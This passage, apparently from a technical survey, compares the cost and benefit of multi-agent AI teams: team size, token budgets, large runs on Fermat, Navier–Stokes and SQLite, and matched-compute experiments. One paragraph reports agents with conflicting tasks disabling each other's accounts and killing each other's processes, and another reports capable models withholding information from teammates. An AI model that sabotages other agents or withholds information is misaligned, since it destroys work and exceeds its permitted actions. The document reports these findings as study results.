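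Liu, Kong and Pei checked the theory in simulations that follow its assumptions, and compared its predictions with the results of Kim and colleagues. They have not measured β, γ and ρ for a real team and used them to predict its score. The model is also closer to repeated voting than to the finance team, whose members each did a different part of the work. Liu, Kong and Pei argue that different roles would lower ρ or raise γ, but neither number measures how much more a team can read when its members read different material.

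### Separate contexts and shorter waits

*How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, June 2025) describes a team built for that purpose. A lead agent plans the research and saves its plan outside the conversation, because the program cuts off its context beyond 200,000 tokens. It then starts several subagents, each with its own context window, assignment and tools. They search in parallel and return condensed findings, and the lead agent either writes the report or starts more subagents.

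A team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's internal research test. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found the answers by dividing up the companies, while the single agent searched slowly, one item at a time, and failed.

This comparison did not hold token use equal. According to Anthropic, agents typically use about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. Anthropic presents the extra token use as the main reason that teams work. In its analysis of BrowseComp, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought this to 95%.

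These figures are correlations, so they don't establish that using more tokens would make an agent do better. On the long software projects in *SWE-Marathon*, the attempts that used the most tokens succeeded slightly less often than those that used the fewest. Anthropic also found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the token budget on Sonnet 3.7 did. The argument for using a team is that one agent eventually fills its context window and can't make good use of a larger budget, while several agents can.

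Separate contexts can save tokens if the work splits into independent parts. In the earlier cost calculation, one coding agent reads about 3.8 million tokens over 80 steps. Four workers that take 20 steps each read about 1.2 million between them, because none of them rereads the others' contexts. No worker's context exceeds about 26,000 tokens, compared with 92,000 for the single agent. The coordinator's calls and any duplicated work reduce the saving, and caching makes the dollar saving smaller.

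Anthropic had problems with subagents duplicating each other's work. When the lead agent gave brief instructions about a semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Early versions of the system also started 50 subagents for simple questions. Anthropic changed the lead agent's prompt to specify one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten only for complex research. Unlike the PlanCraft teams, this system can therefore give a small task to a single agent.

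The lead agent starts three to five subagents at once, and each uses at least three tools in parallel. Together, these changes also cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions compared with Anthropic's earlier sequential version. The lead agent still has to wait for the slowest subagent in each group and cannot redirect the others in the meantime.

Anthropic considered most programming a poor fit for teams of agents, because it has fewer independent parts than research and agents were not yet good at coordinating while they worked. *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, later reported that two coding models working together performed worse than one alone.

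A more capable model can be a worse team member. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested agents that were told to maximise the group's revenue and could help each other without giving anything up. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the best possible joint result, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. Small rewards for sharing helped those models, and explicit rules for communicating roughly doubled the performance of models that had failed through lack of skill.

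Anthropic's choice of a strong leader with cheaper workers may not suit every team either. Kim and colleagues tried seven mixtures of stronger and weaker models under a coordinator on BrowseComp-Plus. The mixtures averaged 12.6 percentage points below a team using only the stronger model. Accuracy was 19% with GPT-5 leading GPT-5 nano and 21% with the roles reversed, so a strong leader did not make up for weak workers.

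### How many agents

Kim and colleagues estimate that the number of turns grows with the number of agents as

turns = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

which means that doubling a large team more than triples its turns. They conclude that on a fixed budget, each agent has too little capacity left for reasoning beyond three or four agents. The formula rests on systems with one to four agents that also differed in how they communicated, so it partly reflects the arrangement rather than the size. In a separate test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate peaked earlier, and the coordinator's team gained little beyond five.

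Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, varied team size over a wider range. The title refers to Frederick Brooks's book on software projects, known for the observation that adding people can slow a project down. Teams of 1 to 32 agents running Kimi K2 Turbo, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, developed eight web applications, including an online shop and a library system. Wu and colleagues looked for the size with the fewest tokens per agent,

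*T*ₚ(*n*) = *T*ₜ(*n*) / *n*

where *T*ₜ is the total for the team. The minimum was close to eight agents for seven of the applications and at six for the other.

The total number of tokens used to build an application, however, rose with every increase in team size, so eight agents used more than any smaller team. If one agent used 100,000 tokens and eight used 400,000, the figure per agent would halve while the total quadrupled. Dividing by the number of agents favours larger teams even when the extra members contribute nothing. The team-size experiment measured only tokens, so it does not show whether eight agents built better software than one.

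Wu and colleagues compared Claude Code with a team of specialist agents under a coordinator on five applications. The team completed 85.7% of the required functions on average and Claude Code 82.0%, with almost the same number of tokens (7,437 and 7,280). These were short jobs of seven or eight model calls, whereas separate context windows matter most on long tasks. The team was slower, at 215 seconds compared with 160, mainly because it took more than twice as long as Claude Code on one inventory system.

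## Runs with hundreds or thousands of agents

Wu and colleagues tested up to 32 agents. In 2026, AI companies ran teams of 45 to about 10,000 agents, mostly to obtain a result rather than to measure what the extra agents added. A larger team can finish sooner, cover more of the task or do better work, and a run that shows one of these gains may provide little evidence of the other two.

### Forty-five agents looking for security flaws

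Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes one of the few large runs with a comparison group. Anthropic asked 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. It gave them all the same prompt, a virtual machine each and a shared forum. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents to different sections of the code.

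The team found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, or one for every 102,000 tokens. The separate agents found 21 with 6.5 million, or one for every 310,000. But Anthropic had told the separate agents to look in the core directories, and about half of the flaws the team found were outside them. Counting only flaws in those directories, the team used about 200,000 tokens per flaw. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on this measure, and the remaining difference could be due to chance because the separate agents found only 21 flaws. Much of the team's advantage therefore came from its freedom to look elsewhere, which Anthropic could also have given to the separate agents.

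Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, and Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary. The benefit is one-sided, though, because the separate agents found only nine flaws that the team had missed. The team kept finding about ten flaws per million tokens, and at that rate it would have found about 64 more with another 6.5 million tokens.

The steady rate is evidence that this team would have found more flaws in a longer run. The team had 45 members throughout, so the rate doesn't show whether a larger team would have done better. Its agents built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic predicts that such specialisation will eventually beat uncoordinated search. A coordinated team running Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

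### Copies that make the same choices

Searching for flaws suits a large team because one agent can miss a flaw without spoiling another's work. The agents still have to look in different places, but copies of one model tend to make the same choices.

In an early version of another experiment, Anthropic started 30 agents at the same moment and asked them to build a game. Eighteen of them created a branch, a separate line of work in the code repository, with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a fiction workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each agent in another group to build something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer, which renders images by following rays of light, or a compiler that can compile itself. These agents could message each other, but those with similar projects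 still ran into similar failures.

An invented example gives a sense of the cost. Suppose 1,000 agents each pick one of 1,000 equally useful tasks at random. On average, they cover

1,000 × (1 − (1 − 1/1,000)¹⁰⁰⁰) ≈ 632

different tasks, and the other 368 agents repeat work. If half of the agents all prefer the same task and the rest choose at random, the team covers only about 394. If the agents claim tasks from a shared list, it covers all 1,000.

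Agents that react identically can also overload the resources they share. In one experiment, agents managed job queues on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They all adopted the same tactic, checking the queue up to 30 times a second, and one run produced 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. Anthropic expects more variety among agents in ordinary use, since they will have different histories and won't all run the same model.

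Agents that talk to each other may still fail to pool what they know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also knew some of the facts that favoured the right one. After discussion, a majority chose correctly in about 85% of trials with Claude Mythos 5 and in 17% to 36% with the other models. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

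### Two formalizations of Fermat's Last Theorem

Anthropic's two largest published team runs both relied on a shared record of which agent was doing what. The agents formalizing Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had to write out every step in Lean, a language in which a computer can check the whole argument. The theorem states that no positive integers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2.

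The first attempts failed. Anthropic reports that the agents made some early progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University lab, reports that the agents also duplicated work. The effort succeeded in August 2026 after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform built around a graph of mathematical statements.

If a theorem follows from two lemmas, an agent adds the lemmas to the graph and links the theorem to them. Other agents can query the graph for unproved statements that are ready to work on, then prove one or split it further. Each statement and its proof have their own file, which lets many agents work at once without editing the same text. Agents can also search plain-language descriptions of the statements to find results already proved.

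In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, agents usually checked a statement before other agents worked on it, because Lean rejects faulty proofs but doesn't flag false statements. These checks caught several false statements early. The agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day, more than 10,000 by the sixth and about 30,300 by the end, so the work did not slow down as the project grew. People occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal.

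The second run used 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, without Prove2Me. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes the setup. Anthropic told the lead to divide the problem and assign the parts, and told the helpers to expect work from the lead and ask it about unclear tasks. It gave no other guidance on how to organise the team. The program running the agents also sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time left.

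Each agent had its own virtual machine and its own branch of the code. The agents shared a Postgres database, where they claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work. Postgres groups changes into transactions that take effect completely or not at all. If two agents try to claim the same lemma at once, the database can accept one claim and refuse the other. Agents submitted finished proofs to a common main branch, where a grader checked them.

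| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Model | Comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |
| Material from Anthropic | The goal, in one line | 60 statements, their definitions, a sketch of the route and 47 proved lemmas |

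The second run was about nine times as fast as the first, but the number of agents explains only part of that. It needed a third as many tokens and produced them about three times as fast. Its thousand agents together wrote about 70 million output tokens an hour, compared with about 23 million in the first run. Some of that increase may be due to the model, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) puts the new version's output speed at up to 30% above its predecessor's. The second team was more than ten times as large, and its average agent wrote less than a third as many tokens per hour. Many of the thousand agents were probably waiting for much of the time, either for work or for Lean to finish checking.

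There is also little reason to credit the extra agents with the saving in tokens or the shorter proof. The newer model may have found more direct arguments, and it started with much more help. The 60 statements were the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it, so the team did not have to discover which intermediate results to aim for. A fixed list also makes parallel work easier, because one agent can build on a milestone while another is still proving it. Forty-seven lemmas is far fewer than the 29,500 theorems in the first proof, but a single lemma can take a great deal of work.

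A controlled test of team size would give the same model the same material and change only the number of agents. Martin mentions runs with 100 agents, but these shared one machine, and more than half had to stop or restart because it ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Anthropic removed this hardware limit by giving each agent its own machine.

At Fable 5.2's public price, the second run's output alone would cost about $80,000. Anthropic published the experiment the day it released Fable 5.2 and used the result to promote the model. Lean checked the proof, so it can be trusted regardless of the company's interest, but the check doesn't show that a thousand agents were the best way to find it.

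### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids. One of the Millennium Prize Problems is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that this can happen.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company ran agents on an internal model significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI divided the agents into groups whose members could message each other, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups worked on versions of the problem that require proving that flows stay smooth, and others on versions that require proving the opposite. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once.

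Nearly 100 agents, working for about 50 hours, settled a smaller, related question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. This led OpenAI to move agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and give them the Euler solution. Later it used its coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. It also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model partway through.

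The agents finished the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and check it in Lean. The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages between agents. That is about one message per 48,000 tokens, which suggests that the agents spent far more effort on their own work than on writing to each other. These counts don't include the effort of reading messages, which grows with the number of recipients.

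OpenAI used about 300 billion output tokens across all the problems it tried. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that this would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price, which would put the Navier–Stokes share at about $6.5 million. The internal model's true cost is unknown, but Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives spoke of "millions of dollars".

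In Wang and colleagues' terms, OpenAI ran several large teams side by side and needed only one of them to succeed. Lean could confirm a correct proof from any of them. Dividing the agents this way widened the range of approaches. OpenAI also encouraged the groups to differ, which may have countered identical agents' tendency to choose the same route. The groups were no longer independent once Codex passed ideas between them.

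The run shows that a very large team can produce a major result, but not how much its size contributed. OpenAI reports no smaller run on the same problem for comparison, and the model, the supplied Euler result and the decisions to redirect agents all affected the chance of success. The Euler result took only about a hundredth as many agents. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Ramez Naam (2026) doubts that large numbers of parallel agents will bring dramatic increases in capability. The Navier–Stokes proof does not settle the question, because OpenAI had a much better model as well as a much larger team.

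### Building one program together

Large software projects are harder to divide among agents than a search for flaws, because agents change code that others depend on. To see how teams handle this, Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game for the browser. It measured the share of pull requests (proposed code changes) that were merged into the main codebase.

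That share fell as the teams grew, steeply for the older models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests but completed few of them. The agents often produced conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes into the game, but mainly because the typical agent worked on files that no other agent touched. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high share of accepted changes with substantial work on shared files.

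Anthropic tried three ways of organising the teams: letting them form freely, assigning roles, and appointing one agent as chief executive. The choice made little difference. Newer models combined their work more smoothly, but every version of the game was bad, with a confusing interface and a pace too fast for any human player to follow.

Conflicts can also become hostile when agents have incompatible instructions. In a separate experiment, Anthropic told three agents to each convert the same program to a different language, without telling them about each other. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that kept killing the others' processes. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, but most runs with the two older models ended by force or not at all.

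*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, by Lin, describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, tried to build a web browser from scratch with hundreds of agents. At first the agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file. Each agent had to lock the file before changing it, but agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, so 20 of them did about as much work as two or three. Removing the lock reduced the waiting, but the agents still chose small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the hard parts.

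Agents claimed tasks as in the second Fermat run, but in that run a database handled simultaneous claims and a lead agent assigned the work.

Cursor then separated planners from workers. Lin describes the final design in *Towards self-driving codebases*. A root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can delegate part of its scope to other planners, which can do the same. Each worker completes one task in its own copy of the code and sends back a report with its findings and concerns. Workers don't communicate with each other, so adding one doesn't create more messages for the others.

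The system ran for a week without human intervention and, at its peak, made about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour. Cursor told Willison that about 2,000 agents were running at once at the busiest point. Cursor gained some of this speed by tolerating a small, steady error rate. When it had required every commit to be fully correct, a single typo could halt the system while many agents tried to fix it. Cursor suggested having an agent clean up a copy of the code before release.

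Lin reports that the design scales linearly, in that its token output rises in proportion to the number of agents. Token output measures activity rather than progress, and the browser was still far from polished. Cursor's next project showed a large gap between activity and progress.

### What Cursor's planners and workers cost

Cursor asked an old and a new version of its system to rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, without access to the original code, the tests or the internet. Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, reports that after four hours the new version passed between 73% and 85% of a hidden test suite, depending on the models, and the old one between 11% and 77%. All the new version's runs eventually passed every test.

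With Grok 4.5, the old system made 68,000 commits in two hours, about 70 times the new system's rate. It also produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts, where two agents had changed the same code in incompatible ways, and Cursor had to pause it. One file, which 1,173 agents had worked on, accounted for 7,771 of the conflicts. The old system built three packages for handling SQL, the database's query language, because planners repeated each other's work. The new system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours and passed 80% of the tests.

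Cursor had changed several things at once. Planners now had to make sure that no two of them decided the same question, and they recorded their decisions in shared documents. A neutral agent resolved conflicts, other agents split up files that had grown too large, and reviewers with different information looked for mistakes. The new system also wrote far less code. When Claude Fable 5 planned and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, did the work, both versions passed the full suite, but the old one wrote 64,305 lines and the new one 9,908.

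The costs below are for the new system. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* lists all four.

| Planner | Worker | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |

Workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run, so their price has a large effect on total cost. GPT-5.5 workers cost $9,373, while Composer 2.5 workers under Opus 4.8 cost $411. The GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens in total, compared with 2.6 billion for the Composer 2.5 run, and its average cost per token was only about 1.4 times as high. Most of the eightfold difference in total cost therefore came from the number of tokens, although The Decoder attributes the gap in worker costs almost entirely to price.

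Kim and colleagues found that teams mixing strong and weak models did worse than teams of strong models alone. Cursor's results seem to conflict with this, but its cheap workers were not especially weak. The Decoder reports that Composer 2.5 is on par with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on benchmarks. A detailed manual also leaves workers less to decide than an open-ended search does.

Cursor has a commercial interest in the outcome. It sells fleets of agents and makes Composer 2.5, and SpaceX recently bought its parent company. Lin refers to Grok 4.5 as "our" model, so the three cheapest combinations all include a model from Cursor or its owner. Cursor wanted to test GPT-5.6 Sol but used GPT-5.5 instead because the newer model fell into runaway spirals that Cursor had no time to fix.

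The SQLite experiment compared two ways of coordinating agents but did not vary team size. Much smaller teams have also built large programs. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes 16 agents that spent $20,000 writing a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel. Sixty-four copies of a prerelease Fable 5 did most of the rewrite of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, in 11 days for about $165,000. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared teams with single agents on a coding benchmark. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and the difference in score was statistically significant in only one of four comparisons.

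## Experiments that compare the axes at equal cost

The teams of agents that Vals AI tested cost up to five times as much as single agents, so a higher score would not show that a team is the better use of the money. Only a comparison at equal cost could show that, and few such comparisons involve agents that act in an environment. Most of these compare two or three axes, and they measure cost in different units from one another.

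### More steps, longer thinking or more votes

Shen and colleagues compared three ways of spending tokens in June 2025. They ran Gemma 3 12B on 62 tasks drawn at random from WebArena's 812, with a limit of 30 steps. The basic agent solved 23.8% of the tasks. They then gave it more compute in one of these ways:

- More interaction: when the agent tried to stop, the program asked it to check again, once or several times.
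- Longer thinking: at every step, the program interrupted the agent one to four times before it acted, with phrases such as "Wait, let me think deeper".
- Voting: the agent sampled 3, 5 or 7 actions at every step and took the most common one.

Shen and colleagues plotted success rate against tokens per trajectory. More interaction raised success to 28% or more, while longer thinking levelled off at about 26%. Voting used the most tokens and gained the least. For a similar amount of compute, longer thinking and voting each gained less than 3 points.

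Longer thinking changed the agent's action only 15% of the time, usually by reordering subtasks, whereas a check at the end changed it about 25% of the time. But the basic agent already reasoned before each action. Without any reasoning, it solved only 14.8% of the tasks, so the first short chain of thought added 9 points, more than any of the three methods added afterwards. The experiment therefore compares interaction only with thinking beyond that first chain.

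Shen and colleagues also combined the methods, applying each one once and averaging three runs.

| Method | Success | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 23.81% | |
| One check | 26.14% | 2.33 |
| Longer thinking | 24.81% | 1.00 |
| Voting | 25.03% | 1.22 |
| One check and longer thinking | 26.33% | 2.52 |
| One check and voting | 27.36% | 3.55 |

The gains from checking and voting add up exactly (2.33 + 1.22 = 3.55). Combining checking with longer thinking gains 0.8 points less than the sum of their separate gains, which is half a task out of 62. The paper's conclusion that the gains don't add up is therefore true of only one of the two combinations. The longer runs are better evidence of a limit, because too many checks or too much thinking lowered the success rate.

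### How uncertain a five-point gain is

A rise from 23% to 28% of 62 tasks is three more successes. If the two scores came from separate samples of 62 tasks, the 5-point difference would have a standard error of about 8 points and a 95% confidence interval from roughly −10 to +20 points.

That overstates the uncertainty, because both agents attempted the same tasks. In the most favourable case, the extra checks gained three tasks and lost none. Even if checking made no difference on average, there would be a one in four chance that all three changed results went the same way. Repeated runs help, but even if three runs gave 186 independent attempts per method, the standard error of the difference would still be about 4.5 points, almost as large as the gain. If each method attempted a separate sample of tasks once, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 23% and 28% would require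 about 1,200 tasks per method, more than WebArena contains.

The order of the three methods is even less certain, because the difference between 28% for interaction and 26% for longer thinking is little more than one task.

### How far the result carries

The experiment tested weak versions of the two losing methods, voting and thinking longer. Voting is the simplest form of action search, and on WebArena-Lite it scored 42.4%, compared with 47.9% for Lee and colleagues' selective arbiter. Gemma 3 12B is a small model that was not trained to use a long chain of thought, as reasoning models are, so a newer model might gain more from thinking longer. Shen and colleagues also did not test tree search, repeated attempts or a team of agents.

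Measuring cost in tokens may favour interaction. If the counts cover only the text the model generates, they leave out the pages and screenshots it reads at every extra step. Several votes at one step share the same input, which is cheap to reuse with caching. Counting the input at cached prices could therefore narrow the gap between interaction and voting.

But 30 steps is a narrow range for testing interaction. *IterResearch* (2025) raised the limit from 2 to 2,048 turns on 200 BrowseComp questions, and accuracy rose from 5.5% to 50.1%, most steeply between 16 and 128 turns. Its agent works from a summary that it repeatedly rebuilds within a fixed 40,000 tokens, so its context doesn't fill up. Shen and colleagues' agent kept only its three latest observations. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (2026) treats the number of past screenshots an agent can see as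 a separate way to spend compute, because each screenshot adds tokens to every call.

Extra steps help most when the limit is cutting attempts short. Liu and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. With a limit of 50 tool calls, it made 46 on average and solved 36.8% of the tasks. Raising the limit to 70 increased the success rate to 63.0% and the cost per task from 18.5 to 21.6 cents. A second attempt would cost more than the extra 3.1 cents. Telling the agent how many calls it had left also raised success under the 50-call limit to 55.4%, for less than half a cent more per task. A higher limit is much less useful on WebArena, where most tasks need about six steps.

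### One search after another, or several at once

Search agents can spend the same budget on continuing after a doubtful answer or on making several independent attempts. In the Google study *Cost-effective Agent Test-Time Scaling*, Daruki, Hsu and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of both on one scale that combines tokens and tool calls. They found that agents working sequentially tend to search too shallowly, while parallel attempts raise costs by repeating tool calls. Their system, CATS (unrelated to CATTS, the selective arbiter), divides the budget between the two approaches. It reached higher accuracy with fewer tool calls and at lower cost.

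Liu and colleagues measured a similar difference in dollars. They compared BATS, which checks each proposed answer and either continues or starts again, with a majority vote over independent attempts. On BrowseComp-ZH, a set of 289 questions about the Chinese web, BATS with Gemini 2.5 Pro scored just over 37% at about $0.23 per question, while the vote cost more than $0.50 for a similar score. BATS can stop as soon as an answer passes its check, whereas the vote requires every attempt to be run. In the worked illustration of retries, stopping early likewise reduced the average number of runs from three to 1.42.

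This compares two complete systems, because BATS also plans its searches and summarises its history, while the agents in the vote do neither. When it spent its whole budget on BrowseComp, BATS scored 24.6% at about $1.10 per question. One standard attempt scored 12.6% at 9.9 cents, so BATS cost about eleven times as much for nearly twice the accuracy.

Price assumptions can change the results of these comparisons. Li and colleagues counted every input token at full price when they estimated the cost of long trajectories and repeated attempts. This overstates the cost of long trajectories where a provider discounts cached input.

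In *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?*, Simhadri (2026) counted all the tokens that Gemini 2.5 Flash used under five methods on three benchmarks. These were HotPotQA (questions that require several facts), FEVER (claims to check against evidence) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The agent could take at most seven tool steps per attempt. Each cell below gives accuracy and tokens per task.

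| Method | HotPotQA | FEVER | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 38.3%, 9,200 | 62.2%, 3,500 | 75.7%, 3,700 |
| One attempt, then a revised answer | 39.2%, 12,400 | 63.7%, 6,000 | 85.9%, 4,800 |
| Vote over three attempts | 44.4%, 27,800 | 63.3%, 10,800 | 79.2%, 11,400 |
| Three attempts merged by the model | 42.8%, 35,400 | 66.7%, 15,000 | 87.7%, 13,900 |
| Up to seven attempts with criticism | 46.0%, 46,600 | 78.4%, 18,700 | 84.7%, 5,700 |

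The revision step rereads the finished attempt and can correct the answer, but it can't search again. It added 10 points on the mathematics problems using 28% more tokens, but only about 1 point on HotPotQA using 35% more. This fits Shen and colleagues' argument that further thinking helps when the agent already has the information and does little when a fact is missing. However, 75.7% is a low score for this model on school mathematics, so the revision may partly be correcting mistakes caused by the agent format.

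The last row is too optimistic because the program checked each attempt against the correct answer and stopped if they matched. A deployed agent would have to judge its own answers, and it could accept wrong ones or reject right ones. The table therefore doesn't show that retrying in sequence beats voting in real use.

### Wider or deeper searches

Other work from 2026 compares depth (more turns by one agent) with width (more work done in parallel). In *WideSeek-R1*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a lead agent and its subagents together, all using the small model Qwen3-4B. The lead agent has no search tool and can only assign subtasks. It waits for every subagent to report before starting the next round.

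The system was tested on WideSearch, where an agent fills a table with facts about many separate items. The main score, item F1, combines the share of the agent's entries that are correct with the share of required entries that the agent found.

| Qwen3-4B | One agent | Lead agent with subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Without the training | 20.1% | 31.2% |
| With training | 28.1% | 40.0% |

Using subagents added 11 to 12 points with or without training, and training added 8 to 9 points with or without subagents. Xu and colleagues report that giving one agent more turns soon stopped helping, while the trained team kept improving with more subagents. The trained team scored nearly as high as a single agent running DeepSeek-R1, which scored 41.3% and has almost 170 times as many parameters. Neither system completed more than 0.4% of the tables without an error.

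The scaling comparison measures one side in turns and the other in subagents, so it doesn't show which is better for the same number of tokens. Repeated attempts by a single agent could also be competitive. The best of four attempts by the trained single agent averaged 39.2%, almost the same as one run of the trained team, but reaching that score would require a selector that always picks the best attempt.

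A single agent can also search more widely by requesting several tool calls in one step. *W&D* (2026) found that more parallel calls improved the performance of every model it tested and reduced the number of turns needed to find the answer. All the results go into one context, so the agent doesn't have to summarise them for other agents. It also rereads its history fewer times, but its context fills up faster. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 instead deploys subagents that solve parts of a task in parallel. A matched test of the two approaches would show whether separate contexts help enough to justify the messages they require.

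### Debate and voting on exam questions

In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, a student workshop paper at the ACL conference, Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for compute more carefully but used no environment. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. They estimated each method's computing time, including the time a chip spends moving the model's weights out of memory.

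The methods included self-consistency (majority voting over separate answers), debate, and a mixture of agents. In a mixture of agents, several copies of the model first answer the question. The copies in each later layer read all the answers from the previous layer and write new ones, and a final copy merges the last set.

| Method | Best setting | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | | 64.3% |
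| Majority vote | 10 answers | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture of agents | 5 copies, 4 layers | 71.4% |

Debate beat voting by 1.3 points, and the mixture beat voting by 2.7. Each score has a 95% confidence interval of about 3 points either way, so debate's lead in particular could be due to chance. Wunderlich and colleagues also picked the best setting of each method on the same questions they used to score it. This gave debate and the mixture more chances of a lucky score, because they have two settings to vary and voting has one. Still, the mixture also did well on a second benchmark and with a smaller model, which makes its lead more credible.

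Each method could spend up to about 20 times the cost of one answer, but they didn't all spend the same amount. The gains from voting levelled off at around ten answers, so spending more of the budget on it would not have helped much. Wunderlich and colleagues recommend voting when the budget is below about three times the cost of one answer.

Tran and Kiela found that one agent did at least as well as a team with the same number of thinking tokens. This is compatible with the result from Wunderlich and colleagues because the baselines differ. Tran and Kiela let one agent reason for longer, while Wunderlich and colleagues compared teams with many short answers from a model that isn't trained for long reasoning. When Llama repeatedly criticised and rewrote its own answer, it did worse than when it answered once.

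*TUMIX* (2025) is closer to agents that act, because its agents use tools. It runs agents that use tools in different ways on Humanity's Last Exam and has them refine their answers over several rounds. This method scored higher than the others tested, including repeated runs, with fewer model calls and tokens. Repeating each agent four times in the first two rounds raised the best score further, but much less efficiently.

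### Separate agents, small teams and one large team

Wang and colleagues ran the broadest matched comparison with an environment. In November 2026 they gave each method the same number of agent-hours on the 12 long tasks described earlier, where only the best submission counts. An agent-hour is one agent running for one hour. This includes time spent communicating, so an agent that reads its teammates' posts has less time for its own work.

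A budget of 100 agents running Qwen3.8-27B allowed 100 separate agents, ten teams of ten, or one team of 100. Ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. The table shows six of the tasks, each on its own scale.

| Task | Best of 100 separate agents | Best of ten teams of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Formalising mathematics | 19.0 | 54.8 |
| Locating groundwater pollution | 89.3 | 109.0 |
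| Classifying nodes of a graph | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Fast attention code for a graphics processor | 11.83 | 16.54 |
| Placing advertisements | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| Fast text-generation code for a graphics processor | 2.36 | 2.16 |

Wang and colleagues tested one team of 100 agents on four tasks. It scored below the ten small teams on all four tasks and below the best of 100 separate agents on two.

They explain this with the formula for the best of several attempts. With teams of size *k*, a budget of *B* agents has an expected best score of

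*μ*ₖ + *σ*ₖ · *a*(*B*/*k*)

where *μ*ₖ and *σ*ₖ now describe the score of one team, and *a* is the same function as before. For 100 separate agents *a* is 2.51, for ten teams it is 1.54, and for a single team it is 0. If the standard deviations are equal, teams of ten win when working together raises the average score by more than 2.51 − 1.54 = 0.97 standard deviations. On the graph task, it raised the average from 52.1 to 79.0, or 2.3 of the separate agents' standard deviations. One large team has to win on its average alone, because there is no second result to choose from.

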